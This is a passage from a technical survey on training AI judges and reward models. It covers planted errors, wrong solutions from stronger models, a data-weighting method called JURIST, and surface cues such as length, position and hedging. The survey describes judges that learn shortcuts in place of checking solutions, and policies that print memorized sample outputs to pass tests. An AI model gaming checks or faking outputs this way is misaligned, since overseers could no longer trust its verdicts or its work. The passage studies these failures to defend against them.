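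*SPC* (2025) describes a similar method for single steps. One model learns to turn a correct step into a wrong one, and another completes the solution several times from each version. The researchers keep the two steps only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75 percent of the time and the altered one never does. This check needs only the known final answer, but it is indirect. It discards a wrong step if the second model ever repairs the error, and it keeps a garbled step that confuses that model. The researchers train a critic on the remaining steps to judge one step at a time.

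Prompting a model to insert flaws is simpler, but the results may need more review. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) produced some of its flawed solutions this way, then had human experts review and sometimes rewrite them.

### Reusing correct work in the wrong place

Wrong steps can also come from correct solutions. Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from a solution and presented it as the next step at an earlier point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root might appear before the simplifications that lead to it. This expanded their set from about 26,000 pairs of steps to 220,000 without new human labels.

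On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the reward model accepted fell from 69.3 to 47.1 percent, while the share of right steps it rejected rose from 4.3 to 12.7 percent. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the combined score for flawed and sound solutions rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on three harder sets. The model may only have become stricter.

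Agrawal and colleagues also excluded from their training set every pair in which the starting model scored the wrong step higher than the correct one, because they considered such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably.

A later step that appears too early may still be true, so labeling it an error could also teach a judge to penalize correct solutions that skip steps.

CodeScaler, by Zhu and colleagues, uses programs written for other problems as negatives. Such a program may be flawless for its own problem, so a scalar model can't reject it on code quality alone. A judge that reads the problem would probably reject most of these programs easily and learn little from them. Agrawal and colleagues similarly say that steps from unrelated problems are often too easy.

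A solution to a slightly different problem is harder to reject. If the shop charged tax on the jacket's original price, the customer would pay 80 × 0.75 = 60 dollars plus 8 dollars in tax, or 68 dollars in total. This solution contains no arithmetic error, so to reject it as an answer to the original problem, a judge has to notice that the tax applies to the reduced price. Whitehouse and colleagues altered chat requests in a similar way, but for math a program can confirm that the answer is wrong.

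### Hard negatives compared with ordinary ones

No published experiment seems to train the same judge twice with the verdict reward, once on hard negatives and once on random ones. The closest comparisons involve training policies or scalar models.

Lu et al. and Di et al. both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs by making the right solution more probable relative to the wrong one. *AceMath* (2024) describes a scalar reward model for math. Sorting responses by reward score before choosing among them worked better than choosing at random. But such sorting can select clear cases as well as confusing ones, so this result isn't direct evidence for hard negatives.

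| Study | What it trained | Negatives | Result compared with ordinary or random negatives | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Policies, 1.5B | Selected sampled errors | 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K and MATH | Different weights for pairs |
| Di and colleagues | Policies, 3B to 8B | Errors by a trained writer | 0.9 to 5.0 points higher, averaged over seven benchmarks | Different author of the wrong solutions |
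| Agrawal and colleagues | Step-level reward model, 7B | Later steps added | Accepts 13.5 points fewer wrong steps, rejects 5.5 points more right ones | 11 times as many pairs |
| *AceMath* | Scalar reward model | Chosen after sorting by score | Higher average accuracy | Sorting may not favor hard negatives |

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, DPO with random pairs lowered scores on MATH by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while DPO with selected pairs raised them by 1.5 to 1.9. They attribute the drop partly to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which their verifier helps to filter out. Some of the gain may come from better right solutions rather than harder wrong ones. Their weighting works against their selection rule because it gives more weight to solutions in which the model has low confidence.

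The gains Di and colleagues report look smaller against a different baseline. Their abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03 percent over policies already trained by reinforcement learning, but averaging the seven scores in their main results gives improvements of only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Much of the advantage in the table arises because DPO with ordinary wrong solutions made the policies worse.

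These results are encouraging for judges, but judging differs from generating solutions. Learning to avoid the style of wrong solutions does little to improve a policy's benchmark score, because the policy still has to produce good ones. A judge can get the full reward just by recognizing that style on pairs where the wrong solution has it.

Only some negatives need to be hard. In *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), each ranking task had eight wrong candidates. Raising the number of hard ones from two to four brought most of the gain, and raising it to six brought no further gain. That study trained a model to write user profiles, so the best proportion for a judge may differ.

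### Traces of the edit

The main objection to planted errors is that they may leave traces that a judge can learn to spot without checking the solution. Agrawal and colleagues avoided synthetic edits partly for this reason. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes the same problem in text retrieval, where a model has to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, called negatives. Negatives written by a language model had stylistic quirks that revealed their source. Those taken from existing documents avoided this problem, but some were mislabeled because they were actually relevant.

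Even a one-character edit can look out of place. Few programmers would write `current > 1` in the program above, and a language model would probably assign it a low probability. A judge could learn to pick out the odd line without working out what it does. This would help much less with a policy's own mistakes, which tend to be things a language model is likely to write.

Deleting comments about the bug, as the makers of the dataset in *RM-R1* did, removes only the most obvious traces of editing. A team can go further by editing both programs, so that both show signs of it. The change from `>` to `>=`, which was useless as a bug, could serve as a harmless edit to the correct program. The two edits would have to look equally odd, though, or the judge could still use them to identify the buggy program.

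Pairs can also come from improving a faulty program instead of planting a bug in a correct one. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) describes having one model improve a faulty program written by another, in order to train a model that compares programs. The error is then natural, and any traces of editing are in the better program. If a team mixed such pairs with planted-bug pairs, signs of editing would appear in the right program in some pairs and the wrong one in others.

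Another response is to rely mainly on natural errors. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 70 percent of the records are unedited, and the other 30 percent contain various planted errors. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) acknowledges that bugs made by deleting code look less natural than real ones. The researchers also turned a policy's failed repairs into new bugs, which contain the policy's own mistakes. They used the bugs to train a policy, but a judge could also learn from them.

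Training on planted errors may not prepare a model for natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a failed attempt to teach models to correct their own mistakes. One-fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a correction. Those models were solving problems, and judging someone else's solution may be easier. A team that trains a judge on planted errors can check for the same failure by setting aside some pairs whose errors occurred naturally in sampled solutions. If the judge does much better on the planted errors, it may have learned to recognize signs of planting, or the planted errors may have been easier to detect.

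## Wrong solutions from stronger models

Even if a judge is trained only on natural errors, those errors may differ from the ones it will need to catch, because its training pairs usually come from weaker models than those it will judge. Weak models are cheap to run and often wrong, so they quickly supply problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The checkable pairs in *Reward Reasoning Model*, for example, came from two small models.

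A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and they tend to be better argued. On the stretch problem, a weak model might add up all the positive numbers, while a stronger one is more likely to make the subtler mistake of starting with a best sum of 0. A judge that has learned to reject the first mistake may still miss the second.

### How detection changes with the author

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models write solutions and then judge one another's, one solution at a time. To make the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, likewise caught fewer of the wrong solutions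 written by stronger models.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then searched the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers. Solutions from stronger models had fewer of these flaws. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, when a strong model made an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of its solution was consistent with that mistake, so nothing later looked out of place.

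Harder problems made judges reject more correct solutions, but most judges showed no clear trend in the share of wrong solutions they caught. The two judges that reasoned at length caught more wrong solutions on easier problems.

Some of the drop with stronger models may come from bad labels. If a checker rejects 2 percent of right solutions and accepts no wrong ones, 2 percent of the rejected solutions are right when the model writing them solves half the problems, and 28 percent are right when it solves 95 percent. A judge that approves these right solutions is correct but appears to have missed an error. Even at 28 percent, a judge that catches 68 percent of real errors would appear to catch about 49 percent, well above 17 percent. Zhou and colleagues also rechecked rejected answers with other matching programs and two language models, which should have removed many false rejects, though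 not those caused by a wrong answer key.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad problems instead of relying on answer keys. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and also judged them. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, which produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. The grading rule may exaggerate the difference. It counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a solution that goes wrong early contains many wrong steps to find.

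### How much a stronger judge helps

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, especially on problems of medium difficulty. On hard math problems, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger. Filtering a strong model's solutions with either judge raised the share that were correct by at most about 10 percentage points.

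Later models did much better. When Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and step-level reward models, the weakest judges accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. The average of a judge's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps was 54.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 86.5 percent for GPT-5. More reasoning also raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on a related measure that penalizes a judge for accepting everything, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over many short judgments barely helped the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

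A judge that scores well on weaker models' mistakes can do much worse on stronger models' mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step-level reward model, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions by weaker models, but 37.3 on these olympiad solutions. The olympiad problems were also harder and mostly required proofs, so the strength of the models that wrote the solutions explains only part of the drop.

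### Pairs from one strong model

One way to get difficult pairs is to take both solutions from the same strong model. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for judges, this way. They had GPT-4o write several responses to each question in existing sets on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. They checked the responses with a program and kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. Some responses failed the check only because of their format, so they also had GPT-4o-mini check the responses and dropped any on which the two checks disagreed. This left 350 pairs, of which 56 are math and 42 are code.

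Both answers in a pair come from the same model. Pairing a strong model's right answer with a weak model's wrong one would have been simpler, but the weak model's error may be obvious. Using one model also leaves few differences in style and keeps a judge from favoring its own response over another model's. The method selects questions that the model answers inconsistently, and Tan and colleagues reasoned that on such questions the model will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

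The pairs were hard for the judges of the time. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a simple prompt and 56.6 percent when prompted to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and required a consistent verdict, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score only 25 percent. They nevertheless describe GPT-4o's lower score as no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, reached 80.9 percent.

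To test how much it mattered which model wrote the responses, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8 percent on its own. The second set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but adjusting for that would lower Claude's expected score only to about 64 percent. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own (53.9 against 56.6 percent), so Claude's pairs were probably harder in general, and hardest for Claude. Judges may share the mistakes of their own model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models get stronger, they get worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those of other families.

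A team that mixes models can reverse the usual pairing by taking the good response from a weaker model and the bad one from a stronger model, as described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). One way to get the bad response was to give the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. A judge can't solve these pairs by picking the more polished response. But if every pair followed this pattern, the judge could learn to prefer the weaker model's style. The pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade* are general preference pairs, and no program checked which response was correct.

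### Training on stronger authors' pairs

Pairs like those JudgeBench uses to test judges can also train them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared training on solutions from weaker and stronger models to the same pool of competition-style math problems. The weaker models solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems and the stronger ones 42 to 50 percent. The researchers labeled solutions by answer matching and took both solutions in each pair from the same model. They trained three models as judges, each with three methods, for nine combinations.

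Every judge trained on pairs from weaker models did worse on pairs from stronger models than on the kind it had trained on. When the judges trained on pairs from stronger models instead, eight of the nine did better on those pairs than on pairs from weaker models. In this experiment, the mismatch between training and use seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the pairs.

Switching to training judges on pairs from stronger models raised accuracy on such pairs in all nine combinations. The gains were small with supervised fine-tuning, in which a judge imitates another model's correct judgments. With DPO, they reached 7.6 points for a 24-billion-parameter judge. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on pairs from weaker models, and some trained with DPO improved. Singh and colleagues did not use the verdict reward, so the size of the gain may differ for judges trained with it.

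### Using a few newer pairs to weight many older ones

A team with too few pairs from stronger models to train on can still use them to decide how much each older pair should count, as Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *JURIST*. JURIST is a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that compares two programs, reasons in text and picks one.

The problems come from LiveCodeBench, which records when each was published:

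| Set | Problems published | Authors of the programs | Share of hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Before August 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.0% |
| Small newer set | August 2024 to January 2025 | o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 27.9% |
| Test set | From February 2025 | Mainly DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 46.6% |

On the test problems, the two models that wrote the training solutions are right 23 and 37 percent of the time, and the two stronger models are right about 76 percent of the time. The stronger models' programs yielded only 442 pairs for the small set.

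Let φ stand for the judge's parameters, αᵢ for the weight on training pair i, and Lᵢ(φ) for the judge's loss on that pair. Training has two levels:

φ\*(α) = the φ that minimizes Σ αᵢLᵢ(φ) over the training pairs,

α\* = the α that minimizes Σ Lⱼ(φ\*(α)) over the newer pairs.

The lower level trains the judge on the weighted older pairs. The upper level adjusts the weights so that the resulting judge does well on the newer pairs, which are never used to train the judge directly. Solving this exactly would mean training a new judge for every change in the weights, so Qin and colleagues alternate between one update of the judge and one update of the weights.

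Leaving aside a rescaling by the optimizer, each weight changes in proportion to

ψᵢ × ⟨∇mᵢ, −g⟩.

The factor ψᵢ is the learning signal from pair i. For GRPO, it is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the probability that the judge gets the pair right. This is half the average absolute advantage in a large group. The signal is strongest for pairs the judge gets right about half the time.

The other factor, the alignment, is the inner product ⟨∇mᵢ, −g⟩, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. Here mᵢ is log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), which grows as the judge gets better at pair i. Moving the parameters along ∇mᵢ increases mᵢ, and moving them along −g lowers the loss on the newer pairs.

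Suppose a judge has only two parameters, and training on the newer pairs would move them in the direction (1, 1). A training pair that would move them in the direction (2, 1) has an alignment of 2 + 1 = 3. If the judge gets that pair right half the time, the product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the pair's weight rises. A pair that would move them in the direction (1, −3) has an alignment of 1 − 3 = −2, so its weight falls. A pair that the judge always gets right keeps its weight, whatever its alignment.

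The main version of JURIST divides the training problems into six groups, by two contest sites and three levels of difficulty, and learns one weight per group instead of one per pair. Midway through training, the update favored 62 percent of medium pairs, 60 percent of hard pairs, and 45 percent of easy pairs.

The table shows results for several ways of using the two sets. For each test problem, the judge chose among four programs written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. The numbers are averages over ten evaluation runs.

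| Training | All problems solved | Hard problems solved | Hard problems, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pairs, equal weights | 83.4% | 69.0% | 42.1 |
| Newer pairs only | 82.1% | 66.7% | 40.7 |
| Both sets pooled | 82.8% | 67.7% | 41.3 |
| Older pairs, cut to match the newer set's mix | 82.2% | 66.9% | 40.8 |
| Older pairs, learned weights | 84.7% | 71.6% | 43.7 |

Training on the newer pairs alone left the judge no better than before reinforcement learning, when it solved 82.4 percent of all problems and 67.2 percent of hard ones. Pooling them with the older pairs did not help either, but the pool counted every pair equally, and Qin and colleagues did not try repeating the newer pairs to give them more influence. Matching the mix by deleting older pairs also failed, possibly because it discarded 57 percent of them.

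This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding that training on pairs written by stronger models helps. They could sample such pairs from a pool of 40,000 problems, while Qin and colleagues had 442 pairs.

### A few problems' difference

The test set has 131 problems: 31 easy, 39 medium and 61 hard. Learned weights raised the average by 1.4 percentage points overall and 2.6 points on hard problems, which is fewer than two problems in each case. Qin and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.027 and p = 0.008). But their ten runs re-evaluated the same trained judges with different random sampling, so these significance tests don't show that the gains would hold if the judges were retrained or the problems changed.

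The comparison with DeepSeek GRM, a general-purpose judge with 16 billion parameters, is also based on few problems. All four programs were right on 83 of the 131 problems and all four were wrong on 17, so the choice mattered only on the other 31. JURIST chose a passing program on 90.2 percent of those (about 28 problems), compared with 83.8 percent (about 26) for DeepSeek GRM and 53.2 percent for random choice.

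The reported percentages convert to these numbers of solved problems:

| Difficulty | Problems | Random choice | DeepSeek GRM, 16B | JURIST, 1.7B | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Medium | 39 | 35 | 37 | 35 | 37 |
| Hard | 61 | 33.5 | 41 | 45 | 46 |
| All | 131 | 99.5 | 109 | 111 | 114 |

In a single evaluation run, JURIST solved 45 hard problems, four more than DeepSeek GRM, but its average over ten runs was 43.7. It solved two fewer medium problems than DeepSeek GRM and did no better on them than random choice. In that single run, JURIST solved as many hard problems as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two fewer problems overall. It cost 23 cents, compared with $106 for Sonnet.

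JURIST's lead was larger when o4-mini wrote the programs. JURIST solved 107 problems, while DeepSeek GRM solved 99, about the same as random choice. This result is better evidence that a small judge trained on code can beat a larger general one, but it doesn't test the weighting.

Qin and colleagues found some further support for the weights when they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with three kinds of preference optimization and three ways of assigning weights. None of the nine combinations did worse than equal weights, either overall or on hard problems, though all nine used the same 131 problems.

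It is less clear that the weights correct for the authors' strength. The six groups depend only on site and difficulty, so programs by both training authors get the same weight within a group. Weights for individual pairs could treat the two authors differently, but with GRPO, two versions of these weights scored 69.5 and 69.8 percent on hard problems, compared with 71.5 percent for group weights. The main benefit may therefore come from emphasizing more useful problems.

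The model that wrote a pair does affect what the pair teaches. When Qin and colleagues compared gradients, those of pairs written by one model aligned somewhat more with those of newer pairs by the same model than with those of newer pairs by other models. But every model in the tests had also supplied programs for the training set or the newer set, so the results don't show how JURIST would handle programs from a model it had never encountered.

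### Options and their costs

A team can get wrong solutions from a strong policy by giving it harder problems. The team then needs reliable answers or tests for those problems. Wrong solutions that pass these checks do the most damage when few solutions are right.

Another option is to keep the same problems and sample more solutions, but a model that is nearly always right has to write many solutions before it makes a mistake. Strong models can also be slow and expensive. In Pandit and colleagues' work, Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a single solution. The rejected solutions also need a second check, because more of them will actually be right.

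More solutions to old problems can't fully replace new problems. Nearly all of Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on unfamiliar problems than on new solutions to problems from their training set. A team that tests its judge on training problems will therefore overestimate its performance, even if every solution is new.

As the policy improves, the team can refresh the pairs and continue training the existing judge. When Singh and colleagues did this with DPO, two of their three judges became nearly as accurate on pairs from stronger models as judges trained from scratch on such pairs. Refreshing the pairs costs little if the team can reuse solutions from a reinforcement learning run. Otherwise, the team has to sample and check new solutions each time.

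A team with only a few hundred pairs from the strong policy can use them to weight its older pairs. This weighting lengthened JURIST's training from 13.3 to 16.0 hours on two A100 processors. The small set may not need to match the target tasks closely. When Qin and colleagues drew the set from BigCodeBench instead, average accuracy across four authors fell only from 58.0 to 57.4 percent. With thousands of strong pairs, training on them directly seems the better first choice because Singh and colleagues saw larger gains, but neither project compared the two approaches.

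For proofs, new pairs may require human graders. Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions took more than 500 hours of work, or about two and a half hours each.

Whichever option a team chooses, it should test the judge on errors made by the model the judge will grade. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that synthetic errors, or errors by other models, can't replace these because a judge may do very well on them and still miss the mistakes that the model it grades tends to make. Collecting enough of the graded model's own errors can be hard. If a judge catches 70 percent of 31 errors, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. With 300 errors it shrinks to about 5 points, but a model that is right 95 percent of the time has to write about 6,000 solutions to produce that many.

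## Surface cues that reveal the label

Even when wrong solutions are sampled from the right model, surface cues can still reveal the label, letting a judge predict it without checking the mathematics or the code. Suppose one solution to the jacket problem takes four lines and ends in a boxed answer, while the other runs for two pages and stops mid-sentence. A judge can use length and the abrupt ending to pick the short one, and it will usually be right.

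### What a cue is worth

If the correct solution is the shorter one in 70 percent of pairs, a judge that always picks the shorter one gets an average verdict reward of 0.7 without checking the solutions. A judge that checks every pair but gets only 65 percent right averages 0.65.

A judge that can check solutions also benefits from using length as a cue. Suppose it settles 60 percent of pairs by checking and guesses on the rest. It is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent of the time. If it picks the shorter solution instead of guessing, it is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88 percent of the time, provided length predicts the label as well on those pairs as it does overall. Combining weak cues also improves accuracy. If three independent cues are each right 70 percent of the time, following the majority is right 78 percent of the time.

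The GRPO formula gives the strength of the incentive. Let f be the share of pairs in which the correct solution is shorter, and s the chance that a judge looking only at length picks the shorter one. When the shorter solution is correct, the update pushes the judge toward picking shorter solutions with an average force of √(s(1 − s)). When the longer one is correct, it pushes equally hard the other way. The net push is

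(2f − 1)√(s(1 − s)).

When the shorter solution is correct in 70 percent of pairs (f = 0.7), the judge's incentive to favor it is 40 percent of what it would be if the shorter solution were always correct. At f = 0.5, the incentive is zero, so balancing the pairs removes it even though the judge can still see the lengths.

An experiment in *Of Chains and Gains*, a 2026 paper on image quality, supports this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about a picture and rate it. Some prompts included a hint that correlated with the human ratings. When the researchers reversed two such hints at test time, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones fell from about 0.88 to about zero. A model trained on hints unrelated to quality largely ignored them.

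Moderately predictive cues may do less harm than the arithmetic suggests. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes training an agent to choose between tools, with a cue in the prompt that often coincided with the search tool. The agent learned to search needlessly on math problems when the cue and the search tool coincided at least 80 percent of the time, but hardly did so at 70 percent or below. The researchers tested only one cue and don't know whether the threshold holds elsewhere.

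### How each cue gets into the pairs

| Cue | How sampling or labeling creates it |
|---|---|
| Length | A policy that is stuck may keep trying, which makes its wrong solutions longer, or give up early, which makes them shorter |
| Truncation | The sampler stops at a token limit, and the checker finds no final answer and labels the solution incorrect |
| Missing box | A checker that reads only boxes labels every unboxed answer incorrect, even a right one |
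| Hedging | A policy tends to express more doubt when it is struggling |
| Formatting | Models differ in their headings and stock phrases, and also in how often they are right |
| Comments in code | A policy that is struggling may reason in comments, or run out of space in the middle of one |
| Author's style | The right and wrong solutions come from different models, or from a person and a model |
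| Position | The program that writes the prompts puts the correct solution in the same place too often |

Planted errors can add traces of the edit to this list.

Some cues appear in few pairs but reveal the label whenever they do. Suppose every correct solution boxes its final answer and 10 percent of wrong solutions don't. A judge that picks the boxed solution when only one is boxed, and guesses otherwise, is right 55 percent of the time.

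### Human solutions against machine solutions

The best-known case comes from RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models. Its math portion pairs a correct human-written solution with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) objected in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that people often skip steps, so the two kinds of solution look different.

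One problem is to find the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human-written solution factors 240 and reaches the correct answer, 900, in two short steps. GPT-4's solution takes eight chatty steps and reaches the wrong answer, 225. A reward model that scores shorter solutions higher gets this pair right.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, RewardMATH, in which a model has to score one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, above nine incorrect ones from various models. *AceMath* reports that accuracy exceeded 95 percent on the older pairs, while most reward models reached about 30 percent or less on RewardMATH. Part of that drop comes from the format, because random scoring would succeed half the time with two solutions but a tenth of the time with ten.

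A follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, avoids this problem by comparing single pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions, and separately replaced GPT-4's wrong solutions with wrong ones from a mix of models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that four of their 14 reward models ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Human right, GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4o rewrite right, GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4o rewrite right, mixed models wrong |
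|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 |
| GRM-Gemma, 2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 42.8 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-o1, 7B, step-level | 79.9 | 80.0 | 86.1 |

The OpenAssistant model's score fell from 95.1 to 20.2 percent when only the source of the correct solutions changed. Kim and colleagues suspect a length bias. GRM-Gemma's score rose to 98.4 percent with the same change, but it did worse than guessing once the wrong solutions came from other models. Its high score therefore seems to reflect who wrote the solutions. None of these models reasons in text before scoring, so judges that do may be less easily misled.

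Scores on the original kind of pair were also poor predictors of a reward model's usefulness. Kim and colleagues measured how poorly each model chose among up to 1,024 solutions by one policy. Scores on the pairs in the first column explained 3 percent of the differences between models, while scores on the pairs in the last column explained 82 percent.

Using a dataset's official solutions as the correct ones and sampling only the wrong ones from a model repeats RewardBench's mistake. This is most tempting for proofs. *Proof-RM* (2026) notes that existing proofs mostly come from concise official solutions and that convincing wrong proofs are scarce. The researchers had language models rewrite proofs and write new ones under varied prompts.

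Matching the lengths of human and model solutions wouldn't hide which ones people wrote. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), experienced problem solvers wrote solutions of about 3,000 tokens, far longer than a textbook's. The researchers observed that people usually write up a solution after finding it and state conclusions before the supporting steps, while models work out the solution as they write.

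### Marks of a struggling model

Right and wrong solutions from a single model can differ in length too. For *ShorterBetter* (2025), two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each made ten attempts at each of 150 math problems. When a model gave both right and wrong responses to the same problem, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The same two kinds of model wrote the checkable pairs in *Reward Reasoning Model*. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern for nearly all the models it covers. Wrong responses were longer even well below the token limit, so truncation can't be the only cause.

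Some models write more when they are right. On the Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 tokens when right and 6,570 when wrong. GPT-5 also wrote more when right, and most other models showed no detectable difference. A judge that has learned to prefer short solutions could therefore do worse than guessing on another model's solutions.

How well hedging reveals the wrong response depends on which text the judge sees. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that two distilled models used hedges, and words such as "however" and "alternatively", more often in wrong responses than in right responses to the same question. The signal was much weaker in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination, where models hedged in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. At those rates, a judge shown a random right answer and a random wrong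 one would be right only 57 percent of the time if it picked the less hedged answer and guessed on ties.

Stock phrases can be stronger cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for patterns that separate preferred from rejected responses. In one set of math responses, 86 percent of those containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were preferred. The phrase has no bearing on correctness, but it could indicate that the response came from a model that is often right.

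In code, some cues are partly legitimate. *X-Coder* (2026) examines 700 programs that its model wrote for contest problems. Sixty either contained memorized outputs for the sample inputs or printed a constant or similar guess, and 59 of these failed every hidden test. Those 59 made up 44 percent of the 134 programs that failed. If each failed program were paired with a clean one that passed, a judge that looked only for this pattern and otherwise guessed would be right 72 percent of the time. Rejecting a program because it prints memorized outputs is sound, but it gives the judge no practice at checking an algorithm. *X-Coder* also includes a program that breaks off mid-comment because the model ran out of space, which a judge can likewise reject without following the algorithm.

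### Position in the prompt

If the correct solution always comes first, a judge that always answers "A" earns the full reward. Putting the correct solution first in only half the pairs halves that judge's average reward. But a model may favor one position before training starts. Whitehouse and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which picked the right response in 67.4 percent of JudgeBench's pairs when the responses were in one order and 42.3 percent when they were swapped.

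They trained one version of their 8-billion-parameter judge on each pair in a single random order. They trained a second version on both orders of each pair in the same batch, so that any push toward one position was offset by the reversed pair. A third version received a reward of 1 only if it was right in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that always answers "A" gets no reward, and one that guesses at random averages 0.25.

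The table gives results on JudgeBench in percent. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders.

| 8B model | Right in one order | Right in the other | Position-consistent accuracy | Verdict changes with order, or scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, comparing | 67.4 | 42.3 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Trained on one order per pair | 48.3 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
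| Trained on both orders | 63.1 | 51.4 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 52.3 | 64.6 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Trained to score separately | – | – | 57.7 | 8.0 |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the rise from 42.0 to 45.4 percent amounts to 12 pairs. The results differ somewhat on PPE's correctness set, which has 12,700 pairs. There, training on both orders instead of one raised position-consistent accuracy only from 38.3 to 39.1 percent, while the stricter reward raised it to 43.9 percent. Accuracy in either single order stayed at about 58 percent, so the stricter reward seems to have made the verdicts more consistent between orders without making them correct more often.

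The stricter reward also doesn't stop a judge from relying on the other cues. A judge that always picks the shorter solution makes the same choice in both orders, so it still scores 0.7.

Scoring each solution separately avoids the effect of order, but two solutions may get the same score, and position-consistent accuracy counts such ties as failures. The scoring judge still reached 57.7 percent. Much of its lead comes from the measure, which requires a comparing judge to be right in both orders. If ties count as half, the scoring judge's accuracy is 61.7 percent, against 58.5 percent for the best comparing judge averaged over both orders. On PPE, the same calculation gives 58.5 and 58.8 percent, respectively.

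Both kinds of 70-billion-parameter judge reached 60.0 percent on JudgeBench, and the scoring judge gave both solutions the same score in 16.6 percent of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues found that averaging several scores per solution reduced ties. Ties can make scoring useless when the judge is untrained. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most language models prompted to score RewardMATH's solutions gave right and wrong ones the same score.

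### A cue-only audit

Before training a judge, a team can measure how well surface cues predict which solution in a pair is correct. For each solution, the team records the length in tokens, which model wrote it, whether the text ends properly, whether it has a boxed answer, and the number of hedges, headings, lists and code comments. It then trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the correct solution from the differences between the two solutions' features. A constant term lets the classifier pick up any tendency for the correct solution to come first.

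The classifier uses only the recorded cues, not the mathematics or the code. If it is right about half the time on pairs from problems it wasn't trained on, the cues help it very little in predicting the label. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Training it on one cue at a time shows which cues reveal the label.

Finding hedges requires a word list that fits the policy, because models express doubt in different words. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) describes how to build one. Several language models propose words for doubt and for checking, and the researchers then expand the lists with words from each model's unlabeled reasoning.

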